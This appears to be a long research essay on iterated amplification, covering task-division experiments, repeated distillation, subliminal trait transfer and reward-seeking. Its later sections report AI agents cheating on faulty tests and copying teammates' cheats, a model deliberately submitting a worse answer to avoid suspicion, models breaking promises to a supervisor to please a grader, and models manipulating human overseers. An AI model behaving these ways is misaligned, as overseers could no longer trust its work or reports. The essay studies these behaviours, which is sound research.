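Christiano assumed that people can divide up hard thinking, and left it to experiments to settle whether they can. Researchers have run such experiments since 2018, first with people and later with language models. In nearly all of them, somebody knew how to divide the task before the work began. The results are therefore better evidence about how well people and models do the work once a task has been divided than about how well they can work out how to divide it.

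### Ten minutes each

The main exception is one of the oldest experiments, a relay that Ought ran from September to November 2018 at Shlegeris's suggestion. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of problems that need both a mathematical insight and a working program. One puzzle is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes, then passed the code and a shared page of notes to someone who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. Nobody gave the players a plan, so they had to decide how to divide the work as well as do it.

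The 103 volunteers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per problem. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each, so one person could have solved all 40 in about 13 to 60 hours.

The relay worked best when someone left a next step that made sense by itself. One player recalled a note saying that the program needed a fast test for prime numbers. Writing the test took ten minutes and required no understanding of the wider problem. At other times the same player found ten pages of notes and spent the whole turn reading. The longest chain had 41 players and used nearly seven hours. One wrong line of code survived to the last player because the program had grown too complicated for anyone to find the mistake in ten minutes. That mistake probably contributed to the chain's failure.

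This fits Wentworth's view that dividing work is hard, but Ought drew no firm conclusion. The players were new to the game, only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people, and nobody made a careful comparison with people working alone. A relay is also more restrictive than HCH in that only one person works at a time. Someone in HCH could ask a thousand copies to check one line each, though every copy would still need to know what its line was for. But the relay players could all read the original problem, which most workers in HCH never see.

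### Judging an argument one step at a time

Ought (2020) also tested whether people can judge an argument if each of them sees only one step of it. This time experts divided the argument into steps. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. That expert supported the claim with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then rated single steps. If any step looked weak, the whole claim counted as false.

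Judges who saw a claim without evidence did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the group accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. Calling every claim false would have been 51% accurate. But Ought chose the rule for combining the ratings after seeing the data, and the accuracy was 55% under another rule. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step.

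Some of the mistakes came from the division itself. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called them "rich kids" and "brats", by which the reviewer meant immature adults. The evidence that they were adults was scattered through the review, so no short quotation could correct the impression. The experts knew the claim was false but couldn't show this to someone who saw only one step. True claims could be hard to support for a similar reason, since a reviewer may make it clear over a whole paragraph that a film is good without praising it in any one sentence.

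### Training on a division that is already correct

The toy tasks that Christiano and colleagues used in 2018 tested whether a model can learn from a division of work that a programmer has already written, and left out the problem of finding one. In one task, 64 items are repeatedly shuffled in the same fixed way, and the model has to work out where an item will be after a given number of shuffles. The hand-written program that replaced the human could look up the result of a single shuffle. For 12 shuffles, it would ask the model where the item is after six, then where an item starting from that place would be after six more. The model first learned the answers for two and three shuffles, which the program could work out without help. It could then help with four to seven, then with eight to 15, and so on up to 63.

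The program had to divide only about 7,000 questions for this task, and at most 24,000 for any of the five. Training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues expect realistic tasks to need far more demonstrations, but they think the comparison will still favour amplification, because dividing a question is easier than answering it without help. The difference would matter a great deal if people had to provide the demonstrations.

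OpenAI later tried a similar approach on a task that people do in practice. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A fixed rule cut each book into sections. The model summarised the sections, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until it had one summary of the book. People trained it by writing and comparing summaries of the text for a single step, without reading the rest. Paying them to read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example.

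For the final test, Wu and colleagues used 40 popular books from 2020, which GPT-3 hadn't seen in training. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the other summaries from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and over 15% received a 5, scores that some human summaries also received. On average, though, the model's summaries were much worse than people's. Its summaries of whole books scored lower than its work on any of the parts, because mistakes at every level carried into the final summary. Many read like lists of events. Training on the full tree of tasks did no better than training on its first branch alone.

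Given only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, the model reported a request for the heroine's hand for a dance as a proposal of marriage. A worker who had read the rest of the chapter would have avoided that mistake. Wu and colleagues expect more trouble from themes that build up slowly, such as love or resentment that shows only in small details. Each detail may be too minor to include in a chapter summary, so the theme disappears even if every summary is sensible.

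The fixed rule made this worse because it allowed the model no follow-up questions. In HCH, someone who suspected that two characters were falling in love could ask about it in every chapter. Wu and colleagues think learning how to divide a book might solve some of these problems but not all. The person at the top would still have to suspect the theme before anyone looked for it.

### A million moves without a mistake

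Mistakes that build up from step to step are a serious problem for any large tree. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) showed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that voting can prevent this buildup when each step is simple. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models working alone had failed on stacks taller than five or six disks.

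Meyerson and colleagues gave every move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. Each call received the current position, the last move and a strategy for solving the puzzle, and returned the next move and the new position. The system asked for more answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other, the chance of completing s steps without a mistake is

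(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s)

Suppose the model gets each step right 99.9% of the time. If the system accepts the first answer to every step, it has practically no chance of finishing the puzzle. If an answer must lead by two votes to be accepted, the chance is about 35%, and with a lead of three it is 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues required a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need only a few more votes per step.

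The formula assumes that errors are independent, but some weren't. On a few steps, the model kept making mistakes for no obvious reason. Meyerson and colleagues found that very long or badly formatted answers were often a sign of confusion, so they discarded them. One step still took 18 rounds. Voting would have failed on any step where most copies made the same mistake.

This system works much like the people in Hubinger's proof, who run a machine one step at a time. It shows that random mistakes need not ruin such a computation, at least over a million steps. But it needed no more insight than the proof did, because Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step. They distinguish having an insight from executing a plan, and deliberately tested only execution. Anyone who knows the strategy can write a short program that solves the puzzle.

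Models often suggest the same strategy when nobody supplies one, but the puzzle is famous and has a published solution. In a preliminary test, agents also proposed ways to divide the multiplication of long numbers and voted on the proposals. Meyerson and colleagues call the results promising, though multiplication has a textbook method too. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be divided this finely, or would take too much computation to work out how to divide.

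### Models that choose their own divisions

In *Recursive Language Models*, the model has to decide how to divide the task. The system stores a long text outside the model and tells it little more than the text's length and opening. The model then writes code to open parts of the text and makes further model calls to answer questions about them. The stored text works much like a pointer in strong HCH. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) defines a stricter arrangement, in which each call starts a fresh copy of the model that sees only its own question and returns only its answer. This arrangement looks more like weak HCH, and *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses it as a test case.

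One benchmark in *Recursive Language Models* asks about pairs of entries in a long list, so the model has to compare nearly every entry with every other. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own. It scored 43.9 when it could write code to examine the list but couldn't call any helpers, 58.0 with one level of helpers, and 76.0 with three. More than half of the improvement came from code, and the rest came from adding helpers. With Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, extra levels often lowered scores because coding errors passed from one level to the next. Its score on questions about large programs fell from 66 without helpers to 44 with three levels.

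These tasks have a fairly obvious division, since the model can go through a list entry by entry. A second benchmark better tests whether models can find a division themselves. Its designers built long problems from smaller ones that depend on each other, so a suitable division exists. The researchers tried GPT-5.2 alone, with one level of helpers, and with helpers plus written hints on how to divide the problem.

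| Subject | Alone | With helpers | With helpers and hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6 | 93.0 | 99.0 |
| Logic | 53.6 | 86.7 | 99.0 |
| Chemistry | 37.0 | 50.0 | 52.0 |
| Computer science | 40.4 | 11.0 | 46.0 |
| Mathematics | 26.0 | 5.6 | 32.0 |
| All problems | 38.7 | 50.6 | 65.6 |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did far worse when it managed its own helpers than when it worked alone. With hints, it did somewhat better than alone. The model and the problems were the same, so knowing how to divide a problem accounted for most of the difference. Yudkowsky and Wentworth doubt that a group of limited people would have this ability. But nobody had trained GPT-5.2 to work this way, and training might improve the ability. A small model improved by a median of 28% on four other tasks after training on 1,000 examples of recursive work from unrelated subjects.

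### People working inside a model's division

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested nearly the reverse of amplification. They used 3,957 questions of the kind overseers face, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Google's Gemini divided each question into subtasks, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to human raters, who could change anything.

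The majority answer of three raters was right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with it. With help, the raters did better on the questions that Gemini got right by itself, but on those it got wrong, their accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions, Gemini had filled in 96% of the subtasks, so the raters mostly reviewed its work. Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the change. If it did, this kind of help would be bad for Christiano's purposes, because an overseer is useful mainly when the model is wrong.

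Other ways of presenting the model's work may avoid this. Jain and colleagues had an AI system split sentences into factual claims and search for evidence about each. The system judged 87.7% of 1,918 sentences correctly. When people judged the sentences it was least confident about, the combined accuracy was 89.3%, or 91.3% if they could also see the evidence it had found. Showing them the system's verdict and confidence led them to trust it too much. Even the evidence stopped helping as the raters gained experience, so the kind of help people get may need to change over time.

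### Mathematics from a single prompt

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which had solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported in November that about 45% of the papers included proof code that a computer can check.

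Nobody had divided these problems into steps small enough for a person. The model may have divided some of them, but no human had to show it how. The model therefore produced superhuman results without the method Christiano proposed for reaching them, which makes it harder for amplification to compete. He expected developers to reject a safe method that required far more resources than the alternative, and here the alternative was one prompt to a trained model.

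These results don't show whether amplification has a capability ceiling. A model's success in proving a theorem by itself isn't evidence that a large group of limited people couldn't have proved it. Once a proof exists, a computer can check it in tiny steps, and people could divide up the checking too. Yudkowsky asks whether they could have found the proof. Mathematics also has a clear test of success, unlike the choice of a transit system.

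A trained model's own steps may also be hard to see. UK AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Christiano's proposal depends on well-behaved helpers staying well behaved when they work together. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this for teams of AI agents in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. The agents don't imitate people and work side by side instead of in a tree, so the results are evidence about combining agents in general, not about HCH itself.

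In one experiment, each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests that checked its code was faulty and always failed correct code. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test. An agent could also cheat by writing code specially to pass that test, which the instructions forbade. Among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

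Catching cheats gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats but left them in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who read it still cheated. Vaid suggests that the behaviour spreads because an accepted cheat looks like permission, and because agents can find in the record a method that works when every honest attempt has failed. Adding one line to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Most agents still copied the cheat, so permission can't be the whole explanation.

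Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours. In each network, Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Although nothing was labelled as accepted, the share of agents that cheated still rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Over the whole experiment, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12%.

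This resembles Wentworth's contagious messages, because a bad idea spread among agents who rarely acted on it alone. It also suggests that how much agents can pass on matters. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the new record was empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' written notes, 39% cheated, so most of the effect had disappeared. That is mildly encouraging for weak HCH, in which workers exchange only short messages, but the shared memory in strong HCH is more like the team record.

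The results are limited to programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. But when a team was told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, with no earlier cheat to copy.

The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. A group of only such agents might have stayed honest. But Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, and cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

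## Whether alignment survives repeated distillation

Suppose an amplified team works as Christiano hopes, so that its members divide hard questions sensibly, none of them cheats, and their combined answers are safe. Distillation still copies only the answers, so the trained model could learn to give them without acquiring the team's intentions.

### What a perfect copy would guarantee

Yudkowsky considers imitation the most interesting idea in the proposal. An exact imitation would do what the person would do, even in untested situations, so it would be just as trustworthy as the person. He was prepared to trust some people a great deal, and said he would be more or less content for someone to give Christiano the keys to the universe, expecting to get them back later.

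Exact imitation would also avoid what Yudkowsky calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. In his example, a program solves Rubik's Cubes (X) but also secretly sends mobile-phone signals. It would pass any test of whether it solves the cube, and developers can use such a test as the training score for a powerful search. They can't write a similar score for "does nothing harmful on the side", because they would have to anticipate every possible harm. Careful developers would therefore have to solve new problems that careless ones could ignore and start at once. Yudkowsky thought such problems could plausibly add two years to a careful project.

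Christiano agrees that training for X can produce an agent with some other goal Y. If it has, a stricter test of X won't help, and someone has to find out what the agent is pursuing.

A perfect copy of a trustworthy person would make that unnecessary, but Yudkowsky's objection to the first model fully applies here. Exact imitation takes more ability than outperforming a person, so developers would need a superintelligence before they had a way to align one. He thought they would have to isolate it so strictly that it couldn't even choose which questions to ask people, because it could learn from the answers how people behave.

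### How fast the guarantee disappears

Christiano doesn't rely on perfect imitation, so the important question is how much alignment an imperfect copy keeps. For Yudkowsky, that depends on how the copy differs from the original.

| How the copy differs from Christiano | How much protection Yudkowsky expects |
|---|---|
| It is exactly like him, but five IQ points less intelligent | A good deal, since a slightly duller Christiano wouldn't hide a phone transmitter in a puzzle program |
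| Its outputs are numerically close to his | Very little, if a clever adversary chooses the differences |
| No person can tell it from a human | None against any harm that people can't detect |

Ordinary training comes closest to the middle row because it reduces an average difference between the model's outputs and the examples. Suppose the team's answer is a computer program 10,000 characters long. A copy that changes 20 characters is 99.8% identical, but those 20 may be enough to switch off a security check. To get the copy in the top row, developers would need to know that the model made only the mistakes a less capable person would innocently make.

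Repeated distillation makes alignment harder to preserve. Yudkowsky calls an imperfect copy of a person a D-imitation, where D is the allowed degree of imperfection. A model trained to copy a team of D-imitations, again imperfectly, is a DD-imitation. He said he would become interested in using amplification if both kinds reliably preserved the goodness of the people they copied, and if teams of them could do something important while staying aligned. He also wanted the slowdown to be closer to twentyfold than a millionfold. Neither he nor Christiano estimated how much goodness is lost for a given D.

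### Fourteen million days of human thought

Developers who can't trust any single imitator might train many and compare them, which is roughly what Yudkowsky understood Christiano to have suggested. They would train a million predictors, varied enough that at least one had no goal except to predict people faithfully. When the predictors disagreed, the developers would ask a real person and discard those that had predicted badly. A dishonest predictor could wait years before giving a bad answer, but its disagreement with the honest one would then trigger a test.

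Yudkowsky tried to work out how many tests this would take. He imagined that the full team exchanges a quadrillion messages, and that an attacker can corrupt its final output by tampering with a billion of them. A dishonest predictor therefore has to move only a millionth of its probability from messages a person might really send to harmful ones. Each time a real person answers, the dishonest predictor has given that answer a probability one part in a million lower than the honest one has. After N tests, its odds relative to the honest predictor have fallen to

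(1 − 0.000001)^N

This is about 37% after a million tests and one in 1,100 after seven million. But some dishonest predictors could gamble on how people will answer. Among a million of them, about a thousand could gain a thousand-to-one advantage by luck, so Yudkowsky doubled the number of tests to 14 million. Each test needs a person to think for a day, so 14 million tests would take 56,000 years of work at 250 working days a year. Yudkowsky suspected that every dishonest predictor would need its own 14 million tests.

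He saw other obstacles too. Any exact text message is extremely improbable, so fully comparing two predictors would require their probabilities for every message a person might write, and no computer could store a table that large. He also saw no obvious way to use the scheme with imperfect imitators, because an honest predictor that makes mistakes would fall behind in the same tests that a dishonest one would.

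Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a small fixed number of tests per bad predictor would be enough. He didn't say how, but called it the sort of tricky mathematics that people are good at. If nearly all the million predictors were bad, ten tests each would total ten million, compared with 14 trillion on Yudkowsky's figures. Christiano also said that needing a million people wouldn't rule the method out.

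By then Christiano had mostly lost interest in the scheme. He had listed it as one of three possible ways to train a reliable system but had since become quite pessimistic about it, partly because a million predictors probably wouldn't be enough. Yudkowsky's arithmetic still applies to random sampling of a model's answers. If harmful answers appear once in a million, finding one will usually take about a million samples, so Christiano needed a more direct way to look for them.

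### Looking for the hidden purpose

Christiano relies on the two requirements of his distillation step rather than on perfect imitation. Informed oversight is meant to recognise harmful purposes, and worst-case training is meant to make the model behave well on unusual inputs.

In informed oversight, the amplified team judges the model's actions with help from a second model that explains them. The two models could share weights, so that the second has access to whatever the first has learned. In the Rubik's Cube example, the team could ask why the program writes to memory in an odd pattern. If the explanation has nothing to do with cubes, the team gives the program a low score even though it solves every puzzle. But shared weights don't guarantee an honest explanation, a problem that later work on eliciting latent knowledge tried to solve.

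Christiano had three approaches to worst-case training in mind: searching for situations in which the model is especially likely to behave badly, proving that it never will, and understanding its internal workings well enough to see why it won't. He had become more optimistic about the last two since his earlier discussion with Yudkowsky.

Neither part works alone, because a team must both find a situation in which the model misbehaves and recognise the misbehaviour. Both parts also need an overseer that is smarter than the model. Amplification supplies one only if every earlier round preserved alignment, so the remedy for imperfect imitation relies on the induction it is meant to support. This is not circular if the first model is safe and every round preserves alignment, but a round that fails to do so also weakens the check on the next.

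If both parts worked, imitation could be quite crude. Christiano also argued that alternative approaches to alignment, not just amplification, would have to solve the X-and-only-X problem.

### Armstrong's objections to the induction

In 2018, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong objected to the idea that one model can pass "alignment" on to the next. He pointed out that alignment usually depends on circumstances. For example, a spam filter may be aligned with its users only as long as it has no influence over which messages people send or receive. He had no real objection to distillation itself and thought that experiments would show how well it works.

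Armstrong writes T[n] for the tasks that model A[n] attempts and P[n] for the set of policies it can choose from, a rough measure of its power. If A[n] is aligned on T[n] using P[n], preserving alignment could mean either of two things:

- A[n+1] is also aligned on T[n] using P[n].
- A[n+1] is aligned on T[n+1] using P[n+1].

He thinks developers could probably find a process that achieves the weaker result, in which the new model does the old tasks safely with the old powers. But they want the new model to do more. Honest estimates of passenger numbers for a transit line from one model are little evidence of how its successor would behave when negotiating the construction contracts.

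Many tasks are also neither good nor bad in themselves. Suppose a helper is driving someone to an important meeting and a pigeon is in the road. The decision to brake depends on whether the pigeon is one of many in the city or the last male of its species. The helper needs either the whole context or instructions that cover every such trade-off. Giving every helper the whole context defeats the purpose of dividing the work, and Armstrong thinks that writing complete instructions for anything complicated is as hard as the entire alignment problem.

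He compares the human in later rounds to a king with all-seeing ministers. The human can't follow the details, so copies of the model summarise the situation and predict what each policy would do. They could steer the human to almost any decision by choosing which true facts to mention. They could do this without coordinating, because copies of one model have the same biases. Human preferences are also incomplete and sometimes contradictory, so even a well-meant summary may determine what the human ends up wanting.

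Distillation could then strengthen such habits. Suppose the human asks many copies for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan the human likes. The next model learns to produce acceptable plans quickly. Armstrong expects that after a few more rounds, the models will be extremely good at manipulating the human, who will have only those same models to help detect it. Any imperfect test for alignment has a similar effect, since it favours models that pass it. He warns that looking "more saintly than the saints" may be easier for a corrupted model than for an honest one.

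The humans could also cause misalignment. Someone working in an early round may distrust whoever will be in charge later and ask the AI assistants how to steer that person towards the right decision. Even if the motive is good, the next model would learn to manipulate people.

Dai replied that Christiano wants to preserve corrigibility, which doesn't require a model to have the right values. A corrigible model can leave contradictions in a person's values for the person to sort out. Armstrong doubted that this would work because he had repeatedly failed to make a strong form of corrigibility work. Christiano accepted that his use of corrigibility raised many possible concerns, but didn't see why inconsistent values in particular would cause a problem.

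Corrigibility also partly answers the point about new tasks, because an AI that keeps people informed and in control could do so whatever it is working on. Researchers would need to test experimentally whether a habit learned on old tasks extends to new ones. Armstrong admitted that developers could easily fix his specific examples of manipulation, but he didn't trust a method that was safe only because nobody could think of another flaw. He was more favourable to a modest version in which developers stop after about ten rounds and use the resulting team to work on alignment.

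### A one per cent loss, repeated

The number of rounds matters because small risks add up. Suppose each round has a 1% chance of destroying alignment, independently of the others, and nobody repairs the damage. The chance that alignment survives n rounds is then 0.99^n, which is about 90% for Armstrong's ten rounds, 50% for 69 rounds, and 37% for 100.

An overseer who finds and corrects faults changes this calculation, because a fault in one round no longer has to remain in the next. Let g[n] be the chance that the model is sound after n rounds, and suppose the overseer repairs an existing fault 90% of the time. Then

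g[n+1] = 0.99 × g[n] + 0.9 × (1 − g[n])

This settles at about 98.9%, however many rounds follow. Christiano's broad basin of attraction works the same way, with each team correcting most of the drift it inherits.

But the overseer is a team built from the previous model. If that model can't recognise a certain fault, the team may miss it too, and so may later teams. The right-hand column of the table assumes that one fault in ten is of this kind and that nobody ever repairs it.

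| Rounds | No repairs | Overseer repairs 90% of faults | As before, but one fault in ten is invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% | 98% |
| 20 | 82% | 99% | 97% |
| 69 | 50% | 99% | 92% |
| 100 | 37% | 99% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 99% | 36% |

The decline is slower than with no repairs, but it no longer stops. The actual outcome could be worse than the figures in the right-hand column, because training removes the faults that overseers penalise and leaves the ones they miss. The share of missed faults could therefore grow each round. A model might also acquire a fault that makes it hide other faults, which would end repairs altogether.

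A shared cause can also lower the overall risk. Suppose the 1% chance of failure in each round reflects doubt about a single fact, such as whether the training method works, and that fact is the same in every round. Then the chance of failure over 100 rounds is still only 1%. These rates are invented, so the table can't be used to work out how many rounds are safe. Researchers have begun to measure whether repeated training makes traits fade, persist or grow.

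### Models trained on their own answers

The longest chains of retraining come from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. They gave each language model one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misanthropy, general misalignment, a superstitious belief in luck, and "bliss", a mystical and effusive tone. The model then answered questions about everyday dilemmas. Roe and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the original model on those answers, collected new answers from the copy, and repeated the process. Each copy could pick up the trait only from the previous model's answers.

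Traits mostly faded or stayed about the same, but the result depended on the amount of data. Bliss held roughly steady when each generation learned from 250 or 1,000 answers, and with enough examples at the start it lasted at least 20 rounds. Small amounts of data gave erratic results. A belief in luck that began with 24 examples grew stronger when each generation learned from 30 or 40 answers, but when it began with 26 examples it had almost disappeared by the sixth round.

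In a second set of experiments, models learned from free-form documents, much as they do from internet text. Roe and colleagues tested only three traits this way: bliss, misalignment and pessimism about Nvidia's shares. They counted a trait as amplified if its score, on a scale from 1 to 100, rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth round or later. This happened in 12 of 270 runs.

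Growth was also hard to reproduce. The researchers repeated four cases of growth from the question-and-answer experiments, using new random choices. The belief in luck grew in none of ten attempts, and sycophancy grew in five of ten. When they also retrained the starting model, no attempt reproduced the growth.

Roe and colleagues find this fading reassuring because they worry about harmful traits that snowball. Christiano needs good traits to last, so for him fading is also a danger. Corrigibility would be gone within six rounds if it behaved like the belief in luck that started from 26 examples, but it might survive 20 if it behaved like the bliss trait with plenty of data. Neither comparison is close, because these traits were quirks added to models that otherwise behaved normally, and when a quirk fades, normal behaviour remains.

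With preference training, by contrast, traits grew reliably across a wide range of settings, sometimes to an extreme. Roe and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. They took the chosen answers from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original, and they continued training the latest model instead of starting again with a fresh copy. The traits grew because every round pushed the model further from the original in the same direction.

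When the researchers restarted from the original model each round, this growth mostly disappeared. It remained in only one configuration, where it stopped after the second round. Developers using iterated amplification could do the same, because each team's answers contain the abilities that the next model has to learn. This would require more training, and the fresh model would have to relearn good behaviour from the answers alone.

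When a trait grew stronger, it usually damaged the model in other ways. One model that became more and more superstitious ended up answering almost entirely in lucky emojis, which was easy to notice. Traits grew most reliably under continual preference training, but the damage there was mildest and so gave the least warning. Sentences became shorter, but an AI judge still rated the answers as fairly coherent.

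The experiments used small datasets, two families of models and only 12 test questions per trait. They show that repeated imitation doesn't always make traits grow stronger with each round, at least at this scale.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

In the document experiments, anyone reading the training text could have noticed a misaligned tone. But Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's traits even when the output is unrelated to those traits. They called this subliminal learning.

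Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher model's behavior passes to a student model through distillation. They weakened the teacher's tendency to refuse harmful requests by adjusting its internal activity as it ran. The teacher then answered up to 1,000 harmless questions, and a student with the same starting weights learned from the answers. They gave both models 100 harmful requests and counted how many each fulfilled.

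| Adjustment | Llama-2 teacher | Llama-2 student | Qwen2.5 teacher | Qwen2.5 student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% |
| −0.10 | 14% | 1% | 23% | 12% |
| −0.15 | 45% | 5% | 59% | 25% |
| −0.20 | 94% | 25% | 83% | 41% |
| −0.25 | 97% | 33% | 92% | 60% |

The transfer ratio is the increase in the student's rate divided by the increase in the teacher's. For Qwen2.5 at the strongest adjustment, it is (60 − 6)/(92 − 4), or 61%, which is the strongest effect but still well short of complete transfer. Llama-2 students stayed safe until the damage to their teacher was severe, and then picked up 25% to 32% of it.

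This is a problem for an overseer who relies on reading the training data, because every question in the data was harmless and the damage still reached the student. Informed oversight would have to examine the student itself, or test it with harmful requests, as Konig and colleagues did. Subliminal learning may not occur when teacher and student come from very different base models, but successive models in iterated amplification would probably be closely related.

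Konig and colleagues tested only one round and leave open whether the damage builds up over more. A ratio below 100% suggests that a single fault would fade if each student started from an undamaged model. At 61% per round, about 8% of the fault would remain after five rounds. If every round added the same amount of new damage, the total would level off at about 2.6 times that amount. Both figures assume a constant ratio, but Qwen2.5's ratio rose from 32% to 61% as its teacher got worse.

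### When a grader supplies the signal

Christiano wants the amplified team to score the new model as well as give it answers to copy. Training on scores is reinforcement learning, which could produce a model that tries to do what its overseers want or one that tries to get a high score. The two behave identically as long as the overseers reward the right things.

To distinguish reward-seeking from other motives, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) changed what models believed about their grader, the process that scores them. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy was then given a task it couldn't finish without a restricted tool, and had to promise a supervisor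 not to use that tool.

The models were versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table gives the share of trials in which each broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
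| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could be more honest or much less honest than the early one, depending on which behavior it predicted the grader would favor. On 14 coding tests, o3 also increasingly favored the grader over users or developers as training went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little.

Training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat had a similar effect, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points. Højmark and colleagues report in a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), that Kimi K2.5, also trained to cheat, changed far less.

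Penalising bad behaviour in such a model may teach it only what overseers look for. The model would then behave well as long as it believed somebody was checking. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Christiano's amplified team would be a much better judge than an automated grader, but a model that aimed only for a high score from the team would still look for the team's blind spots.

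vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. So the o3 results show that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, but not how often it does.

One explanation is that training strengthens whatever tends to accompany a high score. Biologists use the Price equation to track how traits spread through a population, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to the answers a model gives. In its simplest form,

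change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, flattering answers are correct 60% of the time and other answers 50%, and the grader rewards only correctness. If training makes each kind of answer more common in proportion to its reward, the flattering share rises from 50% to 54.5% in one step. After ten steps with the same success rates, it reaches 86%. In the paper's toy model, with 512 prompts and 16 actions for each, traits that accompanied good actions became more common and traits that accompanied bad ones became rarer, although the reward did not depend on any of these traits.

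This is a quantitative version of the X-and-only-X problem, in which rewarding X also increases any Y that happens to accompany it. Unlike random copying errors, these increases go in the same direction every time.

Wanting a high score may be a particularly likely Y, because it helps on every task. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy mathematical model to explore this and proposes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, a kind of reasoning that is very rare at the start can dominate by the end if the training is varied enough. That would be a problem for Christiano, whose models need to learn from an ever wider range of questions.

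Researchers at Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research want to replace such arguments with measurements. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring how much each training pressure contributes to a trait's spread. If it works well, developers could see which part of their training was spreading a harmful trait and change that part.

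The quality of the training tasks also matters. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes experiments with four kinds of flawed task, such as one in which models could tamper with their own reward. The models often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

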